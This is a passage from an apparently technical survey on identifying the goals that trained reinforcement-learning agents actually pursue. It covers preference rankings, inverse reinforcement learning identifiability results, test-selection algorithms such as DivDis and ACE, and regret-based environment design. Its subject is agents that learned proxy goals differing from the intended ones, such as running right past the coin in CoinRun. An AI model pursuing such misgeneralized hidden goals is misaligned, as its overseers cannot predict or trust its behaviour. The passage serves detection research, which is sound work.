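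A tester could use these predictions to choose which candidate goals to test. For example, if the model predicts that an agent still values blue diamonds from an earlier stage, the tester can check this with a maze that contains a blue diamond. However, the model can only generate candidates from the features it is given, so with only "yellow" and "line" as features, it could not have generated the green channel as a candidate.

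### What a consistent ranking shows

Scores that predict nine out of ten of an agent's choices show that it has a fairly stable order of preference among these objects, in these mazes, when it can get only one of them. This rules out the idea that the agent behaves erratically whenever it meets something new, but it is weaker evidence that the agent has a single goal.

The scores combine how strongly an agent prefers an object with how well it recognises that object. If an agent mistakes black objects for walls, those objects will score consistently low, regardless of what the agent would do if it recognised them. A stable ranking may also come from several separate preferences, as it did with the agents that learned to value crosses in one stage of training and blue in another.

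The scores are also averages over 100 mazes, so what looks like one ranking could be a mixture of two. An agent might prefer crosses in open mazes and red objects in cramped ones, and its average scores would not describe its preferences in either kind of maze. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found evidence of such mixtures in language models. They asked seven models to make repeated choices between pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and it prefers A to B and B to C, then it should choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often fitted their choices better than a single one.

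Those rankings needn't represent different values. Describing one model's answers about which of two US cities had the larger population took nearly five rankings. Because that question has a correct answer, the extra rankings look more like different kinds of error. For the maze agents, a tester could look for a mixture by sorting the episodes by layout and fitting separate scores to each group.

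A ranking fitted to one kind of behaviour may also fail to predict another. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings to seven language models' choices between outcomes, such as which lives to save, and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of comparisons that weren't ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the preferred work 76.8% of the time, so they were able to do better.

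Other behaviour does seem to depend on models' preferences. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models kept working on a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. So a tester has to check whether a ranking based on one kind of choice predicts another kind.

In the mazes, reaching either object ended the episode, so the scores can't show what an agent would do next. A simple check would be to let the episode continue after the agent reaches the cross. An agent whose only goal is to reach a cross should then lose interest in the other object, while an agent attracted to each object in proportion to its score should go on to the ring.

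## How many rival goals behaviour can rule out

Brown and Young tested all 276 pairs of their 24 objects. If the agents' choices had been perfectly consistent, far fewer tests might have been enough, and simple counting shows how few. A test with two possible outcomes divides the candidate goals into at most two groups. Another test can divide each of those in two, so n tests can produce at most 2ⁿ different sets of results. To separate N goals without any noise in the results, a tester therefore needs

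n ≥ log₂ N

Telling apart the five candidate goals in CoinRun takes at least three such tests. The 24 objects have 24! possible rankings, or about 6.2 × 10²³. This is slightly more than 2⁷⁹, so ranking them takes at least 80 comparisons.

Stooke and colleagues built XLand's goals from 212 basic predicates. Up to three predicates can form an option, which gives about 1.6 million options. Up to three options can form a goal, which gives about 6.7 × 10¹⁷ goals if we count every combination separately. A tester who didn't know which of these goals a player was pursuing would need at least 60 tests to find out.

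### Why real tests separate fewer goals

Sixty tests would be enough only if each one divided the remaining goals in half, and most tests split them less evenly. Few XLand goals involve holding the purple sphere, so if the player ignores it, almost all the candidates remain. An even split provides one bit of information, the most that a two-way test can. If the less likely outcome fits only 1% of the goals, the test provides about 0.08 bits on average, and finding the right goal takes over 700 tests like it.

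Goals that can be met in more than one way are also hard to identify. A player that can earn reward by holding the purple sphere or by seeing its opponent may always do whichever is easier. The tester has to block the easier option to discover the other one.

Noise increases the number of runs needed. The maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained stepped on an unwanted object first in about 20% of levels. If each result has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a run provides at most 0.28 bits of information. Ranking 24 objects then takes at least about 285 runs, which is more than the number of pairs of objects (276).

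Recording more than two outcomes can rule out more goals, because an agent's whole path contains more information than the first object it reaches. But recording the path cannot separate goals that lead to the same path, and the calculation covers only the goals on the tester's list.

### Which rewards fit an experiment

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from all possible reward functions instead of a short list of candidates. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much a tester could learn by watching the same agent in several environments.

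They define an experiment as an environment E together with the policy π that the agent follows there. K(E, π) is the set of reward functions for which π is optimal in E. Following earlier work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, they express this as a condition that must hold for every action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for arriving in each state. P_a contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state if the agent takes action a, and P_π contains the corresponding probabilities if it follows its policy π. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent that follows π from there. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the agent's own choice leads on average to states worth at least as much as those action a would lead to.

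Each condition is linear in R, so it slices through the space of reward functions and keeps one side. After several experiments, the reward functions still in play are those that fit all of them:

K = K(E₁, π₁) ∩ K(E₂, π₂) ∩ …

Another environment can shrink this set or leave it unchanged, but it can never bring back a reward function that an earlier one excluded.

Amin and Singh illustrate this with a grid where the agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, but another square, y, could also carry a smaller reward, which the agent collects when y lies on a shortest path to x. After the tester rearranges the walls, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent can stay on a rewarding square indefinitely, y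 must be worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, times as much as x. The original maze gives an upper limit on y's value, because there the agent would leave y to go to x.

They also ran simulations on a 10 × 10 grid in which the tester could change only the walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 random mazes, the largest error was still about 0.97, so the estimate could treat a square worth 1 as almost worthless. Choosing the mazes by algorithm reduced this error to 0.27.

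### Differences that never affect behaviour

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. In experimental unidentifiability, the agent's behaviour in the tests so far fits several reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. A better test can remove this ambiguity, whereas representational unidentifiability remains after every possible test.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, makes no difference to behaviour. Suppose we replace each reward R with αR + c, where α is positive. An agent whose return was G now gets

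(αR₁ + c) + γ(αR₂ + c) + γ²(αR₃ + c) + … = αG + c/(1 − γ)

The last term is the same for every policy, and multiplying by α doesn't change which return is higher. The new reward function therefore ranks all policies in the same order as the old one in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh argue that these aren't really different goals.

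The proof assumes that the agent receives the constant at every step, whatever it does. In many of the mazes described earlier, reaching an object ends the episode, so adding the constant can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the cheese is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and we add 1 to the reward at every step until the episode ends. A mouse that eats the cheese on its first step gets a discounted total of 2, while one that never eats it gets 10. To apply the theorem to such a maze, we have to treat the end of the episode as a state in which the agent stays and keeps receiving the constant.

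Scaling and shifting are also the only changes that never affect behaviour when rewards depend only on the state. Suppose two reward functions are rescaled so that each runs from 0 in the worst state to 1 in the best. They agree on which states are worst and best, but another state is worth 0.4 under the first and 0.6 under the second. If an agent can choose between that state and an even gamble on the best and worst states, the gamble is worth 0.5. The agent will take the gamble under the first reward function and the state under the second.

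The remaining ambiguity is total indifference, where every state gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere reduces each condition above to 0 ≥ 0, so it stays in K after any number of experiments. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the correct reward only when the agent isn't indifferent.

In practice, few people would call an agent indifferent after it had chosen the cheese in all 20 of 20 fair tests. If indifferent agents chose at random, the probability of this would be about one in a million. But random choice is an extra assumption. The definition of an optimal policy also allows an indifferent agent to have a fixed habit of going to the cheese.

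### A tester who can change the laws of motion

Suppose the tester can make any action lead from any state to any other, with any probability. Amin and Singh prove that the number of environments needed to recover the reward function is then at most proportional to

log(d/ε)

where d is the number of states and ε is the largest acceptable error in any state's reward, on the scale from 0 to 1.

The method first finds the best state. In each environment, the tester pairs up the states that could still be the best and lets the agent either stay where it is or jump to the other state in the pair. One environment can contain all these choices, so each environment rules out half the remaining states. The tester can find the worst state in the same way.

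In every other state, the tester then offers the agent a choice between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent when α is 0.3, the state is worth 0.7. The tester can find this value of α by repeatedly halving its possible range, again for all the states at once. With 100 states and an error of at most 0.01, the whole procedure requires about 21 environments.

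This is consistent with the counting bound, because seeing the agent's policy in 100 states with two actions each provides up to 100 bits per environment. Recording 100 rewards to this accuracy takes about 560 bits, so any method needs at least 6 environments.

The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The tester knows all the states, and there are finitely many.
- Reward depends only on the state, and the agent has the same reward function in every environment.
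- The agent acts optimally in each environment.
- The tester sees what the agent would do in every state, including those it would never normally visit.

A trained CoinRun agent doesn't meet the third condition. It would have to learn that a jump now leads to the coin with probability 0.3 and to lava with probability 0.7, but its policy stopped changing when training ended. The theorem still shows that most of the ambiguity comes from having too few environments rather than from relying on behaviour.

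In a later version of the problem, the tester keeps the environment fixed and adds a known reward to the agent's own. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows that the number of tasks needed then grows only with log(1/ε). The added reward also sets the scale of the agent's own reward, leaving only an additive constant unknown. But the paper studies people, who can take the added reward into account, while a network that doesn't observe its rewards would not change its behaviour.

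### Learning from imperfect choices

An agent that always takes the best action shows which option it prefers but not by how much. If it sometimes takes a worse action, its errors also indicate the strength of the preference, because it makes them more often when the options are close in value. Brown and Young's scores rely on the same idea.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Such an agent gives every action some probability and favours those with higher returns. The researchers assume that the tester knows the size of the bonus, λ, and the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Even then, one environment leaves much of the reward function open. For any numbers v(s) that we assign to the states, exactly one reward function fits the behaviour and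 makes those numbers the values of the states:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state. In a maze with 25 squares and four actions, there are 100 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each square add up to 1, so together they provide only 75 independent numbers, which leaves 25 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

The ambiguity arises because behaviour depends on immediate reward and expected later reward combined. Suppose a reward function gives an agent a reward of 9 for entering a room and a penalty of 10 for leaving on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9 when the agent enters, so the two cancel out and the agent behaves as if neither existed. With a discount factor of 0.8, the penalty counts as only 8, and the room becomes attractive.

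Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent with the same reward function under two discount factors, or in two environments, can identify that function up to an added constant. The two settings must differ enough that no set of free numbers fits both, except one that adds the same constant everywhere. Unlike in Amin and Singh's result, the reward's scale is also known, because it affects how often the agent makes mistakes.

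A tester can't change the discount factor of an agent that has already been trained. The tester could train a second agent with a different discount factor, but it might learn a different goal, since agents can do so even when only the random seed changes. The tester therefore has to change the environment instead.

To remove all the free numbers but the constant, two mazes must differ by at least 24 of the 40 possible walls between squares. Those walls, treated as links between the squares they separate, must connect every square to the rest. So many are needed because each differing wall removes at most one of the 25 free numbers. If the mazes differ only by a wall between neighbouring squares u and v, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, any free numbers that are equal for u and v still fit both mazes. A single pair of mazes could easily differ by too few walls, but a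 set of randomly generated mazes will usually have enough differences among them. Cao and colleagues add that when two environments only just meet their condition, small errors in the estimated probabilities can produce large errors in the reward.

Under different assumptions, even a single environment can be enough. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) consider similar agents in environments without randomness, where every episode has the same length and the reward for an action doesn't depend on the time. The agent then takes each path with a probability proportional to e raised to the path's total reward. Comparing how often it takes two paths gives the difference between their total rewards. Working out the individual rewards from these differences means solving simultaneous equations, which requires paths that visit different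 mixtures of squares.

If an agent in a maze of squares must move at every step, its behaviour can't identify the rewards, even up to a constant. If we colour the squares like a chessboard, the agent alternates between black and white, so all paths of the same length from the same start contain the same number of each. With no discounting, adding 1 to the reward on every white square and subtracting 1 on every black one changes the total for each of these paths equally, so behaviour stays the same. Letting the agent stand still solves the problem. More generally, Kim and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from anywhere to anywhere, a long enough episode identifies the rewards up to a constant exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. They advise a neuroscientist studying a mouse's preferences to build a maze where the mouse can stay put.

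One environment is enough here because of the time limit. An agent with two steps left faces a different problem from an agent with ten, so watching one agent throughout an episode is like watching it in several environments. This wouldn't help with the CoinRun agent, which chooses each action from the current image and has no information about how much time remains.

### The same behaviour on a slippery floor

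Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), examines what happens when someone infers a reward function in one environment and uses it in another. In the thesis, the reward can depend on the current state, the action, and the next state.

One of the examples in the thesis is a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. In a simplified version, two reward functions are:

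| Actual move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both reward functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. The two functions therefore lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor the agent never moves diagonally, so it goes right under A and left under B.

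Skalse proves that this can happen whenever two environments differ in even one transition. Among the reward functions that fit the behaviour perfectly in one environment, there are always two that rank policies in the other about as differently as possible, so at least one of them must be far from the true reward. This holds for every true reward function, so assuming the agent's goal is ordinary doesn't help. A small change in the discount factor causes the same problem. Take the room that gives a reward on entry and a penalty on exit. If the amounts are 9 and 10, changing the factor from 0.9 to 0.89 has little effect. If they are 9,000 and 10,000, the same change makes the room worth an extra 100.

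These results are compatible with the more encouraging ones because the two sets of results concern different sets of possible goals. Amin and Singh attach reward only to states, so their agents can't be rewarded for which way they move. Cao and colleagues attach reward to states and actions, so it can't depend on whether the agent slips. A tester who considers more kinds of goal needs more environments to separate them.

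Skalse also finds that when an agent chooses imperfectly in the way these models assume, all the reward functions that fit its behaviour in one environment rank the policies in that environment identically. The ambiguity therefore matters only when the environment changes.

### Goals that differ only where nobody can test

For any goal that fits every test so far, one can construct another that gives the same rewards in every task the tester can build but different rewards elsewhere. No available test can distinguish the two.

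Every object in XLand is black, purple or yellow. Tests with only these colours can't distinguish an agent that always tries to hold the purple sphere from one that does so unless there is a green object in the world, in which case it tries to hold that instead. This is ordinary experimental unidentifiability if the tester can add a green object, but the ambiguity is permanent for a tester whose task generator can't produce one. With 20 untested conditions, each of which might or might not change the goal, there are more than a million variants.

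Time can be such a condition. Stooke and colleagues changed the displayed goal partway through an episode, but they ran each task for 1,350 steps, so they would not have noticed if the agent's learned goal changed at step 2,000.

We can rule out some of these goals without a test if we know how the agent works. The CoinRun agent has no memory and sees only the current image, so its goal can't change after 2,000 steps or after its tenth coin, unless the image shows the step or the number of coins. The XLand agent has a memory, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

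### The appeal to simplicity

Most people would dismiss the green-object goal anyway. "Hold the purple sphere" explains the same behaviour without an arbitrary exception, and nothing in training favoured the exception. If each extra bit in a goal's description halves the goal's probability, adding an exception that takes 10 bits to describe makes the goal 1,024 times less likely.

Standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning include preferences of this kind. Ng and Russell's method, which Amin and Singh adapted, favours reward functions with small or zero rewards in most states. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also favours sparse rewards. When Amin and Singh made this preference too strong, their method set every reward to zero, because the simplest possible explanation is that the agent is indifferent to everything.

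The argument from simplicity works much better against a particular exception than against the possibility that some exception exists, because individually unlikely exceptions can be likely in total. There are 1,024 possible 10-bit exceptions, so if each is 1,024 times less likely than the simple goal, together they are as likely as the simple goal.

A preference for simple goals can't make up for missing evidence either, unless training tends to produce agents with simple goals. Skalse shows that the same limit applies to any rule that picks one reward function from those that fit the behaviour. If two agents with different goals behave identically in the tests, the rule gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one.

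Simplicity may well help choose between rival goals, but the relevant simplicity is that of the network and its training, which can differ from simplicity in English. For example, some maze agents seemed to look for a line only in the green channel. In English, their behaviour sounds like a goal with an exception, "reach a line, unless it's red". But it may have been the simplest solution for the network, because the network didn't have to learn anything extra about red lines.

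This weakens the case against goals that change under untested conditions. A network that relies on one feature can switch its behaviour as soon as that feature no longer coincides with the one we had in mind. The network doesn't have to learn the ordinary goal first and then add an exception, as we imagine, because the exception is only in our description of its behaviour.

Retraining many agents and counting how often each preference appears gives some direct evidence of what training favours. Agent-439's preference appeared in only one of 512 agents, so training probably doesn't favour it. These frequencies are better evidence than a guess about what is simple for a network, but researchers can measure them only in situations they can test.

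### Knowing enough to predict

Many uses of a diagnosis don't require the exact goal, as long as all the goals that testing hasn't ruled out predict the same behaviour on the tasks that matter. In CoinRun, "touch the end wall" and "get as far right as possible" both predict that the agent will run past the coin in ordinary levels. Someone who only wants to know whether the agent will collect coins there doesn't need to know which of the two goals it has.

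Amin and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2017 paper. When the learner can't choose the tasks, it may never identify a person's reward function, because the same task might come up every time. But if the task does repeat, the learner can copy what the person did before. They prove that, whatever tasks arrive, the number of serious mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), where ε is now the largest loss that doesn't count as serious. The number is limited because the learner gains new information about the reward function from each serious mistake.

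For a tester, the calculation is simple if the tasks are a random sample from a stated range and each goal predicts a single outcome in each task. A goal that predicts wrongly in more than 1% of the range has a probability below 0.99ⁿ of fitting all n tests. If the tester named the goal in advance, 299 tests bring this below 5%. If the tester waits for the results and then picks any of the 6.7 × 10¹⁷ XLand goals that fits, the chance that some bad goal has survived is at most

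6.7 × 10¹⁷ × 0.99ⁿ

which falls below 5% after about 4,400 tests. Many goals may still fit at that point, but with 95% confidence, every one of them predicts the agent's behaviour correctly in at least 99% of the range.

A goal that correctly predicts 99% of an agent's behaviour can still be wrong in every case the tester cares about. Suppose an agent always runs right, and the coin is away from the end in only 1 in 200 CoinRun levels. "Get the coin" then correctly predicts what the agent does in at least 99.5% of levels. A tester who cares about moved coins should sample those levels separately and require accurate predictions there too.

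## Generating candidate goals and choosing tests by algorithm

A tester will sample moved coins separately only if they already suspect that the coin's position matters. In the yellow-line mazes, nobody suspected the green channel until researchers had trained many agents. Algorithms can now help list candidate goals and choose tasks that separate them, although researchers built most of these algorithms for other purposes, such as classifying images or learning from human experts.

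### Training models to disagree

Retraining a network many times can reveal unexpected goals, but it mostly produces the goals that training favours. Only 1 in 512 white-line agents behaved like Agent-439. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) instead train a single network to learn several different answers. In their running example, every training photo shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background both score perfectly, and only a photo that breaks this pattern, such as one of a cow in the desert, can distinguish the two.

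Their method, DivDis, gives the network several outputs, called heads, that each make a prediction. Every head is trained to be right on the labelled training photos. On a second set of unlabelled photos, which includes some cows on sand, training pushes each pair of heads towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because a head could always give the opposite of another head's answer while relying on the same feature. A person then labels a few of the photos on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right.

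Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photos of landbirds and waterbirds, where the background always matched the bird in training. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis got 82.4%, while two independently trained networks got 34.8%. Using labels to choose the better of the two independent networks raised their score only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to make different predictions. In a simpler problem with points on a plane, 20 heads together covered the full range of straight-line boundaries that fitted the training data.

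Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun with their algorithm ACE, using models that estimate reward instead of naming an animal. Each input contained the last two images of the game, which show how the agent is moving, and a bar that encodes its action. From these inputs and the unlabelled images of moved coins, ACE produced the two reward functions described earlier, one for the right-hand end and one for the coin. The agent retrained on the coin function got more coins than the original. In one level, the original agent stayed back on the left because of monsters, while the retrained agent jumped straight to the coin and ended the level before the monsters reached it.

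Langosco's group had already proposed both of these goals by hand, so the experiment shows that ACE can recover known candidates but doesn't show that it can find surprising ones. It also didn't separate touching the end wall from getting as far right as possible, because the unlabelled images contained no permeable walls, where the models' predictions for these two goals could have differed.

The person's choice gives the program information about what the designers want, not about what the agent learned. To diagnose the original agent, a tester would compare its behaviour with what each function predicts. If the agent jumps at the wall with the coin in view, its behaviour fits the first function but not the second.

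### How often the candidates must conflict

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a test that the company Aligned AI built for methods of this kind. The test uses images of faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. In the labelled images, the word is always "HAPPY" on smiling faces and "SAD" on the others. The method has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the text, using unlabelled images in which the two sometimes conflict. The share of unlabelled images with a conflict is called the mix rate.

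If both classifiers read only the text, one will always be right and the other will be right half the time, for an average of 75%. A score just above 75% therefore means little. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%.

DivDis works best at a mix rate of about 50%, meaning that the candidates conflict in about half the images. Two independent heads that each answer "yes" half the time will disagree on half the images. If the candidates conflict in only 10% of the images, two heads that matched the candidates perfectly would be far from independent. Training favors independence, so it would push the heads away from the candidates.

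*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the user set a minimum mix rate. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled images and the minimum is 10%. In the standard version with two models, ACE finds the 50 images most likely to be a "yes" for the first model and a "no" for the second, and the 50 most likely to be the reverse. It then trains the models to disagree more firmly on only those 100 images.

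The best minimum depends on the true mix rate. Across six datasets, a minimum of 50% beat the other methods when the true mix rate was at least 50%, but did poorly when it was lower. A minimum of 10% did best at a true rate of 10% and got worse as the rate rose. A tester who doesn't know how often the candidate goals conflict can try several settings and see when the models start to perform poorly, but Daniels and colleagues call their rule for doing this somewhat ad hoc.

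They also acknowledge that the models may disagree over something irrelevant. In CoinRun, one model might learn "the right-hand end, unless the background is blue", which fits the training data if no training level had a blue background. The method can therefore produce candidates that nobody would take seriously and miss ones that matter. Its advantage over the model that Brown and Young used to predict preferences is that it doesn't need a list of features. Given unlabelled mazes with red and green lines, models that read the same pixels as the agent could learn "a line in the green channel" even if nobody had thought of that goal.

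### Splitting the candidates

Once there is a list of candidates, a program can choose the tests. Suppose a mouse has trained in mazes with two dead ends, one on the left and one in the top-right corner. The corner always contained yellow cheese and was always farther from the start. The four candidate goals are to reach the cheese, anything yellow, the top-right corner, or whichever end is farther away. Three test mazes are available, and each run ends when the mouse reaches either end:

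- In maze 1, the cheese is at the left end, and the corner is empty and farther away.
- In maze 2, the cheese is in the corner, and a yellow star is at the left end, which is nearer.
- In maze 3, the cheese is in the corner, and the left end is empty and farther away.

| Candidate goal | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Left | Corner | Corner |
| Anything yellow | Left | Left | Corner |
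| Top-right corner | Corner | Corner | Corner |
| Farther end | Corner | Corner | Left |

Greedy selection picks the task that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, discards those that predicted wrongly, and repeats. Maze 1 splits the goals two against two, while the others split them three against one, so the program starts with maze 1. If the mouse goes to the corner, maze 3 will separate the two remaining goals, but maze 2 won't, because both goals predict the same behavior there. If the mouse goes left, maze 2 will separate the remaining two. Two tests are enough in either case. A tester who started with maze 2 would finish after one test for one of the goals but need three for two others, averaging 2.25 tests across the four goals.

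If the mouse makes mistakes, the program should lower a candidate's probability instead of discarding it. Suppose all four goals start at 25% and the mouse goes to the wrong end 20% of the time. After it goes to the corner in maze 1, the corner and the farther end rise to 40% each, and the other two fall to 10% each. Running maze 3 next would provide 0.27 bits of information on average, compared with 0.18 for repeating maze 1 and 0.10 for maze 2. The program still chooses maze 3, but it may need to return to the others later.

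### How good greedy selection is

Greedy selection picks each test for its immediate benefit, so it can miss a combination of tests that would work better together. Amin and Singh proved that the resulting loss is relatively small. In their setup, the tester chooses from a fixed set of environments and measures progress by the volume of reward functions excluded so far. At each step, the algorithm picks the environment that will exclude the most in the worst case over the agent's possible behavior.

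The proof relies on diminishing returns. An environment never excludes more reward functions later than it would have earlier, because other environments may already have excluded some of the same ones. Let OPT be the volume that the best possible strategy could guarantee to exclude with n environments. Amin and Singh show that some environment always closes at least 1/n of the gap between the volume excluded so far and OPT. After B greedy choices, the gap is therefore at most

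OPT × (1 − 1/n)ᴮ ≤ OPT × e^(−B/n)

which falls to ε once B reaches n ln(OPT/ε). For example, if the best strategy could exclude almost everything with 5 environments, greedy selection would come within 1% of the original volume after at most 24.

Finding the best environment exactly is usually impractical. In their simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, Amin and Singh drew 10 random mazes in each round and used 1,000 sampled reward functions to estimate how much each maze would rule out. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this shortcut, but after 16 mazes chosen this way, the estimated rewards were as accurate as those from 25 randomly chosen mazes. The estimates from random mazes had nearly stopped improving by then, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information.

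### Choosing the environment where a compromise costs most

Volume can be a poor measure of progress, since many reward functions differ only over squares that no sensible route visits. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments according to how much the remaining uncertainty would cost. Their basic algorithm repeats four steps:

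1. Sample reward functions from the current beliefs about the expert's reward.
2. In each available environment, find the compromise policy, which has the lowest average regret across the samples.
3. Pick the environment where the compromise policy's average regret is highest, and watch the expert act there.
4. Update the beliefs, giving more weight to reward functions that make the expert's actions look good.

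In symbols, steps 2 and 3 choose the environment T that achieves

max_T min_π E_R[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)]

where V* is the best possible return under reward function R, V is the return of policy π, and E_R is the average over the sampled reward functions.

Suppose two goals are equally likely, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. Each is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9 per step, and the run ends when the mouse reaches either one. If the cheese is in the corner, the compromise policy has no regret. If the cheese and the corner are each six steps from the mouse in opposite directions, the policy must give one up, and its average regret is half of 0.53, or about 0.27. At three steps each way, it is half of 0.73, or about 0.36. The last two mazes both split the candidates evenly, but the algorithm picks the shorter one because a wrong guess loses more reward there.

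Positive regret for the compromise policy means that no policy is optimal under every sampled reward function. In a maze with two goals and no randomness, this is the same as the stricter test condition described earlier, so the algorithm will skip mazes where one route satisfies both goals. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that once the compromise has zero regret in every available environment, acting on the average of the remaining reward functions is optimal in all those environments. Several reward functions may still fit, but acting optimally in those environments no longer requires telling them apart.

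In their maze experiment, the expert went to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. The algorithm could move obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and it received two of the expert's runs in each maze. After three mazes, it had found all three goals and most of the lava. Watching the expert repeatedly in one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Placing obstacles at random also failed to reveal all three goals, and it made some mazes impossible to solve.

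A larger experiment used simulated robots and a maze with continuous movement. The researchers gave each method 50 demonstrations, trained new policies on the rewards it inferred, and tested those policies in environments the demonstrations did not cover. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 100 means as good as the expert.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
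|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing environments by algorithm helped in the maze and probably for Swimmer. For the other two robots, random choice did slightly better, though the differences are within the margin of error. Using several environments helped more consistently than choosing them by algorithm.

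### From human experts to trained agents

Kleine Buening and colleagues designed their method to learn as much as possible from a handful of demonstrations, because demonstrations from human experts are hard to collect. But a tester can run a trained agent in thousands of mazes overnight and start it from every square. Working out what each candidate goal predicts takes more computation, because it may mean training a new policy for every combination of goal and environment. In the version for simulated robots, the number of policies to train grows with the number of environments considered and the square of the number of rounds, so 20 environments and 10 rounds require on the order of 2,000 policies. For a simple maze, it may be easier to test everything, as Brown and Young did with their 276 pairs of objects.

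A human expert can also plan a new route through an unfamiliar maze, but a trained network may not be able to, and step 4 would treat its mistakes as evidence about its goal. This risk is greater here because the algorithm searches for unusual environments.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., November 2026) added a guarantee that the earlier method lacked. Its algorithm first cycles through all the available environments, because early estimates of the reward are too poor to show which ones are informative. It then picks the environment that would add the most information relative to what it already has. For example, if a demonstration in some maze would add 2 units of information about the value of the cheese, the relative gain is 0.2 when the algorithm already has 10 units and 2 when it has only 1.

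Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from acting on the inferred reward then shrinks roughly as 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments to choose from. In their experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. But the proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "cheese" and "corner", so the algorithm helps to weigh the candidates on a list but can't add a missing feature to the list. The proof also assumes that the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. Other experts introduce an extra error proportional to how far they fall short, which could be large for a network in an unfamiliar maze.

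### Searching for high regret

A tester can also search for levels where the agent has high regret under the intended goal, which requires no candidate goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used such a search to train agents, and they expected it to help because of two theorems.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. As described earlier, such training can allow a policy that pursues the proxy when the levels that penalise it are rare enough. The theorem also shows that if a share β of the levels in deployment are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing, that policy's return can fall short of the best possible by more than βC, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if β is 90% and C is 0.5, the shortfall can exceed 0.45.

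The second theorem concerns minimax regret training, in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent has the most regret and the agent tries to minimize that regret. If the agent gets within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, its return is within ε of the best possible under any mixture of the available levels. This is because the agent can see which level it is in, so a perfect policy would have zero regret in every level. An agent within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in its worst level, and its average regret over any mixture can't be higher. A policy that fails only in rare levels can still pass ordinary training, even if its worst-case regret is 1.

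The theorem assumes an ideal adversary, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical ones in three grid worlds: the mazes with the cheese and the corner, the cheese and the dish, and the keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 100%. They compared three training methods:

- Domain randomisation trains on random levels from the fixed mixture.
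- Prioritised level replay keeps a store of the levels where the agent's regret seems highest and returns to them often.
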